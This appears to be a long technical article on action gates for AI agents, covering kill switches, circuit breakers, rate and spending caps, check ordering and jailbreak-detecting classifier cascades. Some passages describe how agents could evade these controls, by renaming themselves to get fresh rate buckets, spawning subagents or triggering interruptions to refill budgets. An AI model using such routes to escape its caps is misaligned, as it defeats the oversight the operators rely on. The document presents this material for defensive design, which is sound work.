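| Model costs | One step with a huge prompt and a long answer | Price the prompt plus the longest answer the program permits |

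The same bucket code can count any of these. In Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, each check uses one token by default, but the developer can change that number, so a $40 refund could use 40 tokens from a bucket measured in dollars. The bucket's capacity then also limits the size of a single refund. A bucket that holds $300 can't cover a $400 refund however long the agent waits, so the shop should send such a refund to a person.

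Spending caps don't replace caps on the number of calls. An agent that sends one-cent refunds to 200 customers spends only $2, but it also adds 200 entries to the payment log and confuses those customers.

### How much harm a cap allows

Suppose the agent starts sending wrong emails and the stop takes full effect *T* seconds later, where *T* is the whole stopping time. The number of emails that go out in that time is at most

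*N* = *b* + *rT* + *f*

The first two terms are the bucket's limit for a period of length *T*. The last term, *f*, is the number of emails in flight when the period begins. The gate released them earlier, so they no longer count against the bucket, but they can still go out.

With a burst of 10, a refill of 2 a second, a stopping time of 185 seconds and 4 emails in flight, the agent can send at most 10 + 370 + 4 = 384 emails. If a circuit breaker stops it after 20 seconds, the limit falls to 10 + 40 + 4 = 54. Of the 384 emails, 370 come from *rT*, the refill rate times the stopping time, so a smaller burst would barely help. Halving either the refill rate or the stopping time would lower the limit by 185 emails.

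The shop can also use the formula to find a refill rate from the most it is willing to lose. Suppose nobody watches the refund agent for eight hours at night, and the shop could accept losing $1,500. It sets the bucket's capacity at $300 and allows one refund of up to $200 in flight. That leaves $1,000 to spread over eight hours, so the bucket may refill at $125 an hour, or about three $40 refunds.

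If honest customers need more than that at night, the shop has to accept a larger loss or shorten the stopping time, perhaps by paying someone to be on call. The shop should calculate the worst case from the time a person would take to stop the agent, because a circuit breaker may miss the fault.

### One hundred agents

If 100 agents each have their own bucket, the limits add up.

| Who ends the trouble | One agent | 100 agents with separate buckets |
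|---|---|---|
| A person, after 185 seconds | 384 emails | 38,400 emails |
| A breaker, after 20 seconds | 54 emails | 5,400 emails |

Agents that share a model and instructions can easily develop the same fault at once, so the right-hand column is a realistic worst case. The shop can reduce it with one bucket that all the agents share. If that bucket holds 50 emails and refills at 5 a second, the agents together can send at most 50 + 925 = 975 emails in 185 seconds, plus those in flight. At 4 per agent, the emails in flight add another 400, for a total of 1,375. Capping them at 20 across the whole fleet would reduce the total to 995.

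If agents share only one bucket, a single faulty agent can empty it and leave the others unable to work. The usual fix is to give each agent its own bucket as well. Microsoft's toolkit includes a limiter that does this for requests between services. By default, each agent's bucket holds 20 tokens and refills at 10 a second, while the shared bucket holds 200 and refills at 100 a second. Each request needs a token from both, so one runaway agent can take only a tenth of the shared refill, though ten together can take all of it.

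The limits work only if an agent can't get a second bucket. The toolkit's web version identifies an agent by a name in the request header, so an agent that can write its own header could get a new one by changing its name. The gate should take the name from a credential the agent can't alter. Subagents should draw on their parent's allowance, or an agent could raise its limit by starting more of them.

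### Defaults that protect servers

Another limiter in the toolkit sorts agents into four levels of trust called rings. The last column below gives *b* + *rT* for Microsoft's defaults and a stopping time of 185 seconds.

| Ring | Refill per second | Burst | Most actions in 185 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, core system | 100 | 200 | 18,700 |
| 1, privileged | 50 | 100 | 9,350 |
| 2, standard | 20 | 40 | 3,740 |
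| 3, sandbox for untrusted agents | 5 | 10 | 935 |

These limits are sensible for protecting a server from overload, but they would not stop the refund agent's runaway loop, which sends only one refund every five seconds and would never reach any of them. Even the sandbox limit would allow 935 refunds, worth $37,400 at $40 each. A shop that installs the toolkit has to replace the defaults with its own limits for each tool that can do harm.

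When an agent moves to a different ring, the toolkit gives it a new, full bucket, so frequent moves would allow more actions than the formula predicts.

Microsoft's example program also triggers the kill switch when the limiter refuses an agent it has already refused more than ten times. A rate cap alone would let a runaway agent resume as soon as the bucket refills. The shop could do the same as Microsoft's program, but it should count only recent refusals so that a busy agent isn't stopped for refusals spread over several weeks.

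### Two gates, one allowance

Suppose the shop runs two copies of its gate, and $100 remains in the day's refund budget. Two agents each propose an $80 refund at the same time. Each gate reads the $100 balance and allows its refund. The shop pays out $160, although each gate applied the rule correctly. Programmers call this a race because the outcome depends on which gate reads and writes first.

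The remedy is atomic reservation, which checks the balance and subtracts the amount in one indivisible step. Most databases can do it with a single command:

```
UPDATE budget
SET free = free - 80, reserved = reserved + 80
WHERE name = 'refunds' AND free >= 80
```

The database runs the two commands one after the other. The first changes the record and leaves only $20 free, so the second changes nothing and its gate refuses the refund. Microsoft's two-level limiter uses a lock for the same purpose, but that lock works only among threads inside one program. Two copies of the gate on different machines would each keep their own buckets and together allow twice the intended amount.

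Microsoft describes a fault in TokenOps, a system that limits what an agent's run spends on model calls. A research agent and a summarizing agent ran as separate programs under one $2 cap. Each kept its own count of spending, starting at zero, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. The developers moved the count into a ledger that both agents share.

TokenOps offers a choice between speed and accuracy. Its strict setting reads the shared ledger over the network before every call. By default, it reads a local copy and corrects the total just after the call, so simultaneous calls can exceed the cap. The default is reasonable for model calls that cost a few cents, but the shop should check the shared ledger before every refund.

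### Reserve, then settle

A reservation has to start before the gate sends the action and last until the action's cost is known. In the example below, the shop has already spent $400 of a $500 budget.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the refunds | $400 | $0 | $100 |
| The first gate reserves $80 | $400 | $80 | $20 |
| The second gate asks for $80 and gets a refusal | $400 | $80 | $20 |
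| If the payment succeeds | $480 | $0 | $20 |
| If the payment definitely fails | $400 | $0 | $100 |
| If the confirmation gets lost | $400 | $80 | $20 |

The last row shows the runaway loop. If the gate returned the $80 to the budget after every error, the budget would never run out. The reservation should stay in place until a person or a program checks with the payment service.

*Bounded Autonomy* applies this method to model tokens, whose cost nobody knows in advance. Its gateway handles each call in four stages:

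1. **Reserve:** count the tokens in the prompt, add the longest answer the model may give, and set that amount aside.
2. **Dispatch:** record that the call is about to start, then make it. If the outcome is unclear, keep the reservation and don't repeat the call blindly.
3. **Settle:** charge the tokens actually used and return the rest.
4. **Release:** check the result and any side effects before passing the result to the agent.

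At every moment, the ledger must satisfy

*H* = *S* + *P* + *A*<sub>node</sub> + *A*<sub>ordinary</sub> + *A*<sub>recovery</sub>

*H* is the total budget for the run, *S* the tokens already spent and *P* the tokens reserved for calls in progress. The other three terms are unspent tokens: those assigned to specific task steps, those not yet assigned, and a reserve for recovering from interruptions. Each stage moves tokens between terms without creating any. Because a call can't use more than its reservation, *S* can't exceed *H*.

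That guarantee depends on the limit for the longest answer. If a provider reports more tokens than the gateway reserved, the guarantee fails for that run, and the gateway ends the run. Reserving for the longest answer also ties up budget that the call may not need, so when little budget remains, the gateway may refuse a call that would have used few tokens.

Each step gets one allowance, based on how much harmless runs of similar tasks needed. A retry, restart or change of name does not renew it. If a step runs out, the agent may draw on the recovery reserve, which holds 10% of the run's budget, allows three attempts and never refills. If the allowance or the reserve refilled after an interruption, an attacker could cause interruptions on purpose to get more budget.

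### What the ledger saved

*Bounded Autonomy* tested the design on 127 simulated tasks, mostly customer service, with one Qwen model and one DeepSeek model. The comparison agent followed the same task plans without the budgets, the gateway or the recovery reserve. Without an attack, the protection had little effect. The Qwen agent completed 76% of tasks with or without it, and used 0.2% more tokens with it. The DeepSeek agent completed 86% with it and 83% without, a difference of about four tasks.

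The next table gives the Qwen results under the heaviest version of each attack.

| Attack | Average tokens per task, unprotected | Protected | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four blocks of padding that stay in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | From 57% to 43% |
| One tool result padded with 512 KiB of text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | From 43% to 48% |

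The large saving in the second row held for DeepSeek too, at about 74%. This saving doesn't show how much the ledger contributes, because the protected agent also had limits on the size of tool results and passed shorter summaries between steps. The experiment tested only the recovery reserve on its own. Removing it cut the Qwen agent's success under the three attacks from 58%, 64% and 55% to 21%, 23% and 31%, respectively.

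In the first row, the cap reduced how far the attacker could run up the bill, but the agent also finished fewer tasks. Every cap has this kind of drawback. Similarly, a fraudster who uses up the shop's shared refund allowance can keep honest customers from getting refunds. A smaller cap for each customer makes that harder.

TokenOps tries to finish the work before the budget runs out. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with what it has. If the next call might exceed the budget, it lowers the limit on the answer's length, and at the cap it stops the run. In Microsoft's 27 trials, the average cost fell from 6.8 to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. The sample is small, and the comparison was with runs that had no cost control. The figures don't show whether the cheaper answers were as good.

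### Knight Capital's unconnected limits

Stock-trading firms automated orders, and set limits on them, long before anyone used AI agents. On August 1, 2012, a fault at the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong.

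Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, a new instruction activated code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the old code. In effect, orders handled by that code no longer had a lifetime budget. The router traded 397 million shares from 212 customer orders.

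Knight had several limits, and none of them stopped these orders.

| Limit | Why it didn't work |
|---|---|
| Checks on orders before they reached the router | The router created the faulty orders after those checks |
| A price limit of 9.5% from the best market price | It didn't cover orders received before the market opened, which included all 212 |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected | Nobody had connected it to the system that sent orders |
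| A screen that showed the firm's positions | It relied on people, didn't display the limits and lagged in heavy trading |

Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. Senior staff saw the account growing when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from and had no written procedure for disconnecting the router. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven working servers, which then developed the same fault.

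The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate check just before orders left for the market, such as one comparing the orders that entered the router with those that left it. The shop's equivalent is a cap immediately before the payment service, which adds up all refunds on an order and blocks any that would push the total above the order's price. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

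### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Ten years later, limits at Citigroup stopped most of a much larger mistake. On May 2, 2022, a trader in London meant to sell a $58 million basket, a group of stocks traded together. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traces what happened to the order.

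| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The mistaken basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by fixed limits on each stock | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by the trading system after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes after entering them. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by then, and it lost $48 million.

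The fixed limits allowed up to $2 billion and 200 million shares for each stock, but none covered the whole basket. With 349 stocks, the money limit alone would have allowed a basket of $698 billion. Giving 100 agents separate buckets has the same weakness. Citigroup's New York desk had limited the size of whole baskets since 2013, and its limit stood at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that such a limit in London would have prevented the incident.

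London did have a $100 million limit on baskets, but traders could override it. The warning was one of 711 in a single window that showed 18 at a time, and the trader dismissed all the optional ones together. Because market data was missing, the warning didn't state the basket's value. An autonomous agent should not be able to override such a limit, since it may dismiss a warning just as readily.

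Rate limits later held back much of the selling. The trading system suspended 226 orders because they generated messages too quickly. The selling program also spread the orders over the whole day, so it sent out only about $100 million each minute. This kept *r* low while the trader found the mistake, though nobody had intended it as protection against typing errors. Another limit suspended a stock once its price had moved 15%. Citigroup had raised that figure from 5% early in the pandemic and never reviewed it, and the limit caught only eight orders.

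After the incident, Citigroup added the $4 billion basket limit in London and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The new basket limit is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell. It would stop another error of this size but allow one of $3 billion, so the other limits have to stop smaller errors.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's bank supervisor, describes an earlier failure at the same firm. In January 2021, staff switched off a check because another system already performed it. A software bug also switched off the limits on duplicate orders, volume and price. That May, one customer's order turned into a loop that produced about 600 orders a second, and 1,066,493 in total before staff stopped it. The monitoring team received no alert because the alerts came from a limit that was off.

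Traders could also change some limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, they changed the maximum size in a price-quoting system about 985 times without the approval the firm's rules required. At least 31 of those changes raised the limit. In the shop, raising a cap should need the same authority as resetting the emergency stop.

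## Putting the checks in order

If every check must pass and no check changes anything, the order can't affect the verdict. The gate refuses a refund that breaks a policy rule whether that rule runs first or last. The order affects only how much work the gate does, how long the agent waits, and which reason the gate records when several checks would refuse the same action.

### The least-cost order

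Suppose each check takes a time *c* and refuses an action that reaches it with probability *q*. The first check always runs, the second runs only if the first allows the action, and so on. The average time per action is

*C* = *c*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)*c*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *q*<sub>2</sub>)*c*<sub>3</sub> + …

To find the best order, take two neighbouring checks, A and B, and swap them. The checks before the pair run just as often either way. So do the checks after it, because an action reaches them only if both A and B allow it. The swap therefore changes only the time spent on the pair:

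- A first: *c*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>A</sub>)*c*<sub>B</sub>
- B first: *c*<sub>B</sub> + (1 − *q*<sub>B</sub>)*c*<sub>A</sub>

Subtracting one from the other shows that A should go first when *q*<sub>B</sub>*c*<sub>A</sub> is less than *q*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub>, which is the same as

*c*<sub>A</sub>/*q*<sub>A</sub> < *c*<sub>B</sub>/*q*<sub>B</sub>

The checks take the least time on average when they are sorted by running time divided by refusal probability, smallest first. Any order that doesn't follow this rule has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping that pair saves time on average. Repeating these swaps eventually produces the sorted order.

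The rule predates computer security. *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (Grieshop, 1972) recounts that Price published the cost formula for inspecting goods in 1959 and proposed comparing every possible order of tests, which means 120 orders for five tests and more than 3.6 million for ten. Mitten then proved that sorting the tests by the ratio gives the cheapest order.

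The next table applies the rule to the shop, with invented figures and the assumption that the checks refuse independently of one another.

| Check | Time | Share refused | Time ÷ probability | Place by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | 0.05 ms | 0.001% | 5,000 | Fourth |
| Circuit breaker | 0.1 ms | 0.1% | 100 | Second |
| Rate cap | 1 ms | 2% | 50 | First |
| Policy rules | 5 ms | 1% | 500 | Third |
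| Model judge | 800 ms | 4% | 20,000 | Fifth |

The emergency stop is the fastest check, but it comes fourth because it almost never refuses anything. Putting it first costs very little, though.

| Order | Average time per action | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, breaker, rules, stop, judge | 781.4176 ms | None |
| Stop, cap, breaker, rules, judge | 781.4191 ms | 0.0015 ms |
| Stop, breaker, cap, rules, judge | 781.4201 ms | 0.0025 ms |
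| Judge, cap, breaker, rules, stop | 805.7999 ms | 24.4 ms |

At 2,000 refunds a day, the shop's usual order (the third row) wastes five milliseconds a day. Putting the judge first wastes about 49 seconds a day, and the shop pays for about 31 more judge calls per thousand actions.

The same choice arises in databases when a search has several conditions. *Predicate Migration* (Hellerstein and Stonebraker, 1993) gives the example of a search for satellite maps from week 17, on channel 4, that show more than 1% snow cover. Measuring the snow means analysing a whole image, so the database should first discard maps from the wrong week or channel.

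They also recommend caching the results of slow functions, except those whose results depend on the time of day. Most of the gate's checks similarly depend on when they run, so the gate shouldn't reuse their results.

### Checks that refuse the same actions

The simple rule assumes that the checks refuse actions independently of one another, but in the shop the breaker and the cap both react to bursts of refunds. If every action the breaker would refuse is also over the cap, the breaker has nothing left to refuse once the cap has run. Its ratio then becomes infinite, and the least-cost order puts it last, behind the judge.

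*Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) studies this problem for filters that discard records from a data stream. Its method first picks the filter that discards the most records per unit of time, then picks each later filter by the same measure, applied to the records that remain. In an example with eight records and four filters, one order took 20 lookups and the best took 16.

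When checks overlap, no known method finds the best order quickly in every case, but some methods come close. Ünlüyurt's (2025) review of this research, *Sequential testing problem*, cites one whose order never takes more than four times the minimum work. A gate with five checks doesn't need such methods, because a program can try all 120 orders on a few weeks of logs.

However, those logs don't record whether later checks would also have refused an action, because checking stops at the first refusal. Babu and colleagues collect this information by sending a random sample of discarded records through the remaining filters. The shop could do the same with refused refunds, as long as the test run can't pay anyone or use up an allowance.

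Even complete logs cover only faults that have already happened. A breaker that has never refused anything by itself looks useless by this measure, but its designer may have added it for a fault the shop hasn't had yet.

### Why the stop still comes first

The stop's refusal rate of 0.001% is an average over long periods. While the stop is on, it refuses everything in its scope, so its ratio falls from 5,000 to 0.05, easily low enough to put it first. A gate could reorder its checks as their refusal rates changed, as Babu and colleagues' system does, but it would need time to detect the change. One of the sample sizes they mention, 10,000 records, would cover five days of the shop's refunds. It is simpler to always check the stop first and accept the extra 0.0025 ms.

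Stopped agents often keep retrying. If 1,000 retries a second reached a judge that takes 800 ms, about 800 judge calls would be in progress at any moment, and the shop would pay to assess actions it had already decided to refuse. The stop should therefore come before the judge. Putting it fourth would achieve that, but the retries would still send up to 1,000 queries a second to the order database, which the shop's staff also use.

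Retries from a stopped agent could also use up other agents' allowances. Suppose the stop covers one faulty agent, and the cap is a bucket that all agents share. If the cap runs first, each retry draws from the bucket before the stop refuses it, and other agents' customers may have to wait.

The refusal message should also match the reason for the refusal. The web limiter in Microsoft's toolkit gives a refused agent the number of seconds to wait before trying again, which helps when the agent is only going too fast. If a staff member has stopped the agent, it should receive the stop message instead, because a wait time would prompt it to retry.

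The stop also depends on less than the other checks do. It reads one record, whereas the policy rules need the order database and the judge needs a model that another company may host. If the policy rules run first and the order database hangs, an action that the stop would have refused at once is delayed. Some gates also allow an action when a rule crashes. If the crash handler in such a gate mistakenly covers the whole sequence, one broken rule could make the gate allow the action without running any of the later checks, including the stop.

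Existing tools also check for a stop first. Cohorte AI's *Kill Switches*, the documentation for an agent-monitoring tool, describes a program that looks the agent up in a list of stopped agents before it does any other processing. The program doesn't store a stopped agent's events or add them to its measurements. That makes the refusal fast, but staff can't see from the measurements whether the agent is still trying. The function that receives events also returns the same empty value whether or not the agent is stopped, so a gate built on this tool has to check for a stop separately. The shop should at least count the refused attempts.

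Microsoft's toolkit lists its kill switch in the first layer, rate limits in the second and circuit breakers in the third. The shop instead checks the breaker before the cap. Putting the cap first would save only 0.001 ms on average, and the cap has to reserve part of an allowance, while the breaker's first check changes nothing.

### Which refusal wins

A gate needs a clear rule for combining the results of its checks. The safest rule is to block an action if any check refuses it, no matter how many others approve. Each check should therefore return only "refuse" or "no objection", never "allow".

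Suppose a developer adds a policy rule that loyal customers always get refunds under $50, and the gate allows a refund as soon as the rule matches. Those refunds then never reach the judge. If another developer later moves the rule to the top of the list to save time, those refunds also bypass the emergency stop. If the rule returned "no objection" instead, it wouldn't skip any other checks, wherever it was placed.

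People sometimes have good reason to overrule a check. An override should lift one refusal for one action, and the action should still have to pass every other check.

| Refusal | What can lift it for a single refund |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Nothing, short of a reset by an authorized person |
| Breaker on one order | A staff member who has checked that order |
| Rate cap | Someone with the authority to raise the cap |
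| Policy rule | A manager, if the shop's policy permits exceptions |
| Model judge | A support worker who has read the conversation |

The judge's approval can't lift anything in this table, and an approval that staff gave before the stop can't lift the stop.

A gate that ends at the first refusal records only one reason. If the stop refuses 50 refunds, the log doesn't show whether they would have passed the other checks. Each log entry should list the check that refused the action and the checks that never ran. Staff can then run the remaining checks on those 50 refunds, without paying them, while they look for the cause.

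Some conditions inside the gate need only one of several approvals. For example, a policy rule might accept either a courier's record of a lost parcel or a photograph of a broken lamp. For these conditions, Ünlüyurt's rule is to sort the checks by cost divided by the probability of approval.

### Checks that change something

The order of checks can change the result when a check has side effects. Suppose the hourly cap allows one more refund, and the agent proposes a fraudulent refund followed by an honest one. If the cap runs before the judge, the fraudulent refund uses up the cap even though the judge then rejects it, and the cap blocks the honest refund. If the judge runs first, it rejects the fraudulent refund before it counts toward the cap, and the honest customer gets paid.

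With the invented figures, the rules or the judge refuse about one in 20 of the refunds that get past the cap, so a cap of 20 an hour would in effect become a cap of 19. A fraudster could do more damage by sending 20 requests that the judge is sure to refuse, which would block every other customer until the next hour.

The remedy is to reserve the allowance at the cap and release it if a later check blocks the refund. Each reservation also needs an expiry time, because a gate that crashes while the judge is working will never release it. But if the gate is only slow, it may send the refund after the reservation expires, and that refund won't count against the cap. So the gate should mark the reservation as dispatched just before sending the refund, and that step should fail if the reservation has expired. A dispatched reservation never expires by itself, since the money may have left.

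Microsoft's two-level limiter could lose allowance in the same way, because it takes the agent's own token before the shared one. A builder should test whether an agent gets its own token back when the shared bucket is empty.

A refusal should not restore every allowance. A refused refund pays out no money, but it may have used a judge call. The shop can keep separate counters for refunds paid and refunds proposed, and restore only the first after a refusal. The cap on proposals then limits how many judge calls a persistent agent or customer can trigger.

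A half-open breaker's single trial is also wasted if a later check refuses the action. With the shop's figures, this would happen to about 7% of trials, and each wasted trial would keep refunds blocked for another full wait. The gate can avoid most of this by claiming the trial last, after the judge has answered.

### Reading the stop twice

The gate reads the emergency stop first, then spends about 806 ms on the other checks. If a staff member presses the stop during that time, it won't block the refund in progress, because the gate has already read the stop. If 100 agents develop the runaway loop and each proposes a refund every five seconds, about 16 refunds are inside the gate at any moment, and the shop could pay out another $640 after the stop takes effect.

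Programmers call this fault time-of-check to time-of-use. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it hadn't. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) looked for this fault in 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office jobs for agents. In 56 of them, the agent had to read something, such as a calendar, and later act as if it hadn't changed.

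They tried three defences with GPT-4o, an older model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 14% of the vulnerable cases in plans the agent had made. The third defence joined the check and the action into a single tool, so the model had no turn in between. This cut the average gap between check and action from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in tests on a simulated version of Slack, a workplace chat service.

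The figures come from one small study, but the difference makes sense, because the first two defences depended on wording or on recognising danger, while the joined tool removed the slow step. A change within the remaining 0.07 seconds would still go unnoticed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that later work found the same fault in ten open-source web-browsing agents, where a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

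The shop should read the stop again just before the commit point. The second reading takes 0.05 ms and shortens the gap from 806 ms to perhaps 1 ms. The shop still needs the first reading, which keeps stopped agents from reaching the judge. The results of the other checks can also go out of date.

| Check | What may change while the judge works | What the gate does before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Someone presses it | Reads it again |
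| Circuit breaker | Other refunds fail and it opens | Reads it again, and claims the trial if it is half-open |
| Rate cap | The reservation expires | Marks the reservation as dispatched |
| Policy rules | A staff member refunds the order by hand | Compares the order's version number |
| Model judge | The agent edits the action | Sends the exact copy that the judge read |

The last row matters most for email. If the agent can still edit a draft after the judge reads it, the message sent may differ from the one approved. The gate should keep its own copy of the draft and send that.

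Put together, the sequence looks like this:

```
handle(action):
    if stop_is_on(action):      return REFUSE "stopped"
    if breaker_blocks(action):  return REFUSE "breaker"   # reads the breaker's state without using a trial
    hold = reserve(action)
    if hold is NONE:            return REFUSE "cap"
```

    if not rules_permit(action):         reason = "rule"
    else if not judge_accepts(action):   reason = "judge"
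    else if order_has_changed(action):   reason = "order changed"
    else if not mark_dispatched(hold):   reason = "reservation expired"
    else if not breaker_admits(action):  reason = "breaker"   # takes the trial
    else if stop_is_on(action):          reason = "stopped"
    else: return send(action)

    undo(hold)      # returns the allowance and any unused trial
    return REFUSE reason
```

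The gap is much longer when a person has to approve the refund. The approval may arrive the next morning, and the customer may have received the parcel by then. Comparing version numbers isn't enough after such a delay, so the gate should run the whole sequence again, counting the person's approval as one more check.

### Running checks at the same time

A gate could also start all five checks together and refuse as soon as one fails. A refund that passes every check would then take 800 ms instead of 806, a saving of less than 1%, but the shop would pay for about 3% more judge calls. While the stop was on, 1,000 retries a second would again keep 800 judge calls running at once.

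Parallel checks are more useful when two of them are slow. Suppose the shop adds a fraud-scoring service that takes 600 ms and refuses 5% of refunds. For a refund that passes, the service and the judge take 1,400 ms in series and 800 ms in parallel. Running them in parallel adds five judge calls per hundred refunds, because the judge also checks the refunds that the service refuses. The fast checks should still run first, in series, so that a stopped agent never starts either of the slow ones.

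Watt's *An Analytic Model for Colluding Processes* shows that running tasks in parallel can sometimes be faster than running them in any serial order, even on a single processor. The model covers tasks whose running times vary unpredictably and where one success is enough. A gate needs only one failed check to refuse an action, so the result applies to refused actions. An allowed refund must pass every check, so it always has to wait for the slowest one.

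Checks can be batched instead of run in parallel. Ünlüyurt describes a version of the ordering problem in which each batch of tests has a fixed cost plus a smaller cost per test. If the cap and the policy rules both query the order database, one request could fetch the data for both. The emergency stop should not be added to that batch, because a fault in the database would then disable the stop too.

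Developers can safely start the tool while the judge is still running, but only for work before the commit point, such as looking up the customer's card. The payment request itself has to wait for the judge's decision.

### Fast checks and final ones

The usual advice is to start with the checks that are most absolute and take the least computation. This works because the emergency stop meets both criteria, but other checks may meet only one.

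Suppose the law forbids the shop to pay anyone on a sanctions list, and the lookup takes 300 ms and matches one refund in 10,000. Although no one may override a match, the lookup's ratio of time to refusal rate is three million, so the order that minimizes average checking time puts it after the judge. This doesn't change which refunds go out, because each must pass every check. But if the judge refuses a refund first, the gate skips the lookup, and the shop won't know whether the customer was on the list. A shop that has to report matches should run the lookup alongside the judge and keep both results.

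In the opposite case, a check is fast but often wrong. The least-cost rule favours such checks because *q* counts every refusal, right or wrong. If a bug made the policy rules refuse another 10% of refunds, all of them honest, their ratio would fall from 500 to about 45 and they would run first. The judge could not correct the mistake, because those refunds would never reach it. The shop should therefore measure how often a check is right before deciding where to put it.

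### How well fixed rules work

Reddy and colleagues included such an audit in their airline experiment, in which fixed rules raised a cheap model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Each rule was a short program that read the proposed call and the current database, without calling a model or changing any data. The rules ran in order, and the first to refuse a call gave the agent the reason. The researchers judged each refusal by comparing the blocked call with the correct solution to the task. The audit covered the four rules in the main test and a fifth candidate.

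| What the rule blocks | Refusals | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellations that the fare conditions forbid | 161 | 161 |
| Changes to a record the agent hasn't read | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage changes with the wrong allowance or price | 42 | 2 |
| Changes that basic economy fares forbid (not in the main test) | 18 | 15 |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation rule was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The passenger rule was also right every time, but removing it did not lower the rate. An accurate rule can therefore add little on a particular set of tasks, though an airline might still keep it for rare cases.

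With the rules, success rose most on the 26 tasks in which at least one rule refused something, from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, as the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

Fixed rules can enforce a policy where instructions fail. In one task, a customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Two older models handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the rules, compared with at most one in 16 without them. The rule checks the booking in the database, so the customer's story doesn't affect it. A model judge that read only the conversation might believe the lie.

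In another task, the agent kept proposing forbidden changes and the rules blocked each one, so all five runs failed. This protected the database but didn't help the customer. If the rules had run after the judge, each new attempt would also have gone to the judge.

The evidence is limited because Reddy and colleagues tested the rules on the same airline policy and tasks they had used to write them, and found no second benchmark where the rules helped. In the retail test, success fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37, largely because a bug in a rule blocked corrected attempts that the tool would have accepted. They also didn't try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt, which might have achieved some of the same gain, though not when a customer lies about the facts.

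### Sending only doubtful cases to the judge

A fast check that is often wrong can still be useful if it passes doubtful actions to a better check instead of refusing them. Programmers call this arrangement a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces it to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on finding objects in images, where a quick test dismissed most of the image and left the slow tests for the unclear parts. MCP-Guard, a defence for the connections between agents and outside tools, has three stages: a search for known patterns, a trained classifier and finally a language model.

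*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade at Anthropic that guards a chat model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks in this case sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and refused an extra 0.38% of conversations.

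The new system works in two stages:

1. A probe, which is a small calculation on the numbers inside the chat model, scores every conversation as the model writes. It costs almost nothing because the model has already computed those numbers.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model reads the conversation. The system then combines both scores, with slightly more weight on the probe, and decides whether to refuse.

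In a month of real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If the system had refused every conversation the probe sent on, it would have refused about 110 times as many. Because a false alarm from the probe only leads to a second check, the designers could set the threshold low and accept a fairly crude first stage.

The first stage must use very little compute because it runs on all traffic. An earlier cascade used a small language model there, which needed about a third as much compute per call as the second stage, and sent on about 10% of traffic. If one second-stage call counts as 1, the average compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the first stage used more than three-quarters of it. With a probe that uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5% of traffic, the average falls to about 0.055. That drop is close to the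 eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

Paid testers attacked each version, and each attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions counted as a serious weakness.

| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Attempts | Serious weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks on prompt and answer | 100 | 695,000 | 13 |
| One classifier reads the whole exchange | 150 | 226,000 | 2 |
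| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 |

The last system had the lowest rate of weaknesses per attempt, but counts of one, two and five are too small to rank the last three systems. There is firmer evidence that the cost fell by a factor of about 40 between the second row and the fourth with no visible loss of protection. With much effort and automated tools, experts outside the paid programme found attacks on the system in the third row that worked across the test questions.

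A cascade could save the shop far more time than reordering its five checks. The best and worst orders differ by about 24 ms per action. If a fast screen sent only 5.5% of refunds to the judge, the judge's average time per action would fall from about 775 ms to about 43 ms.

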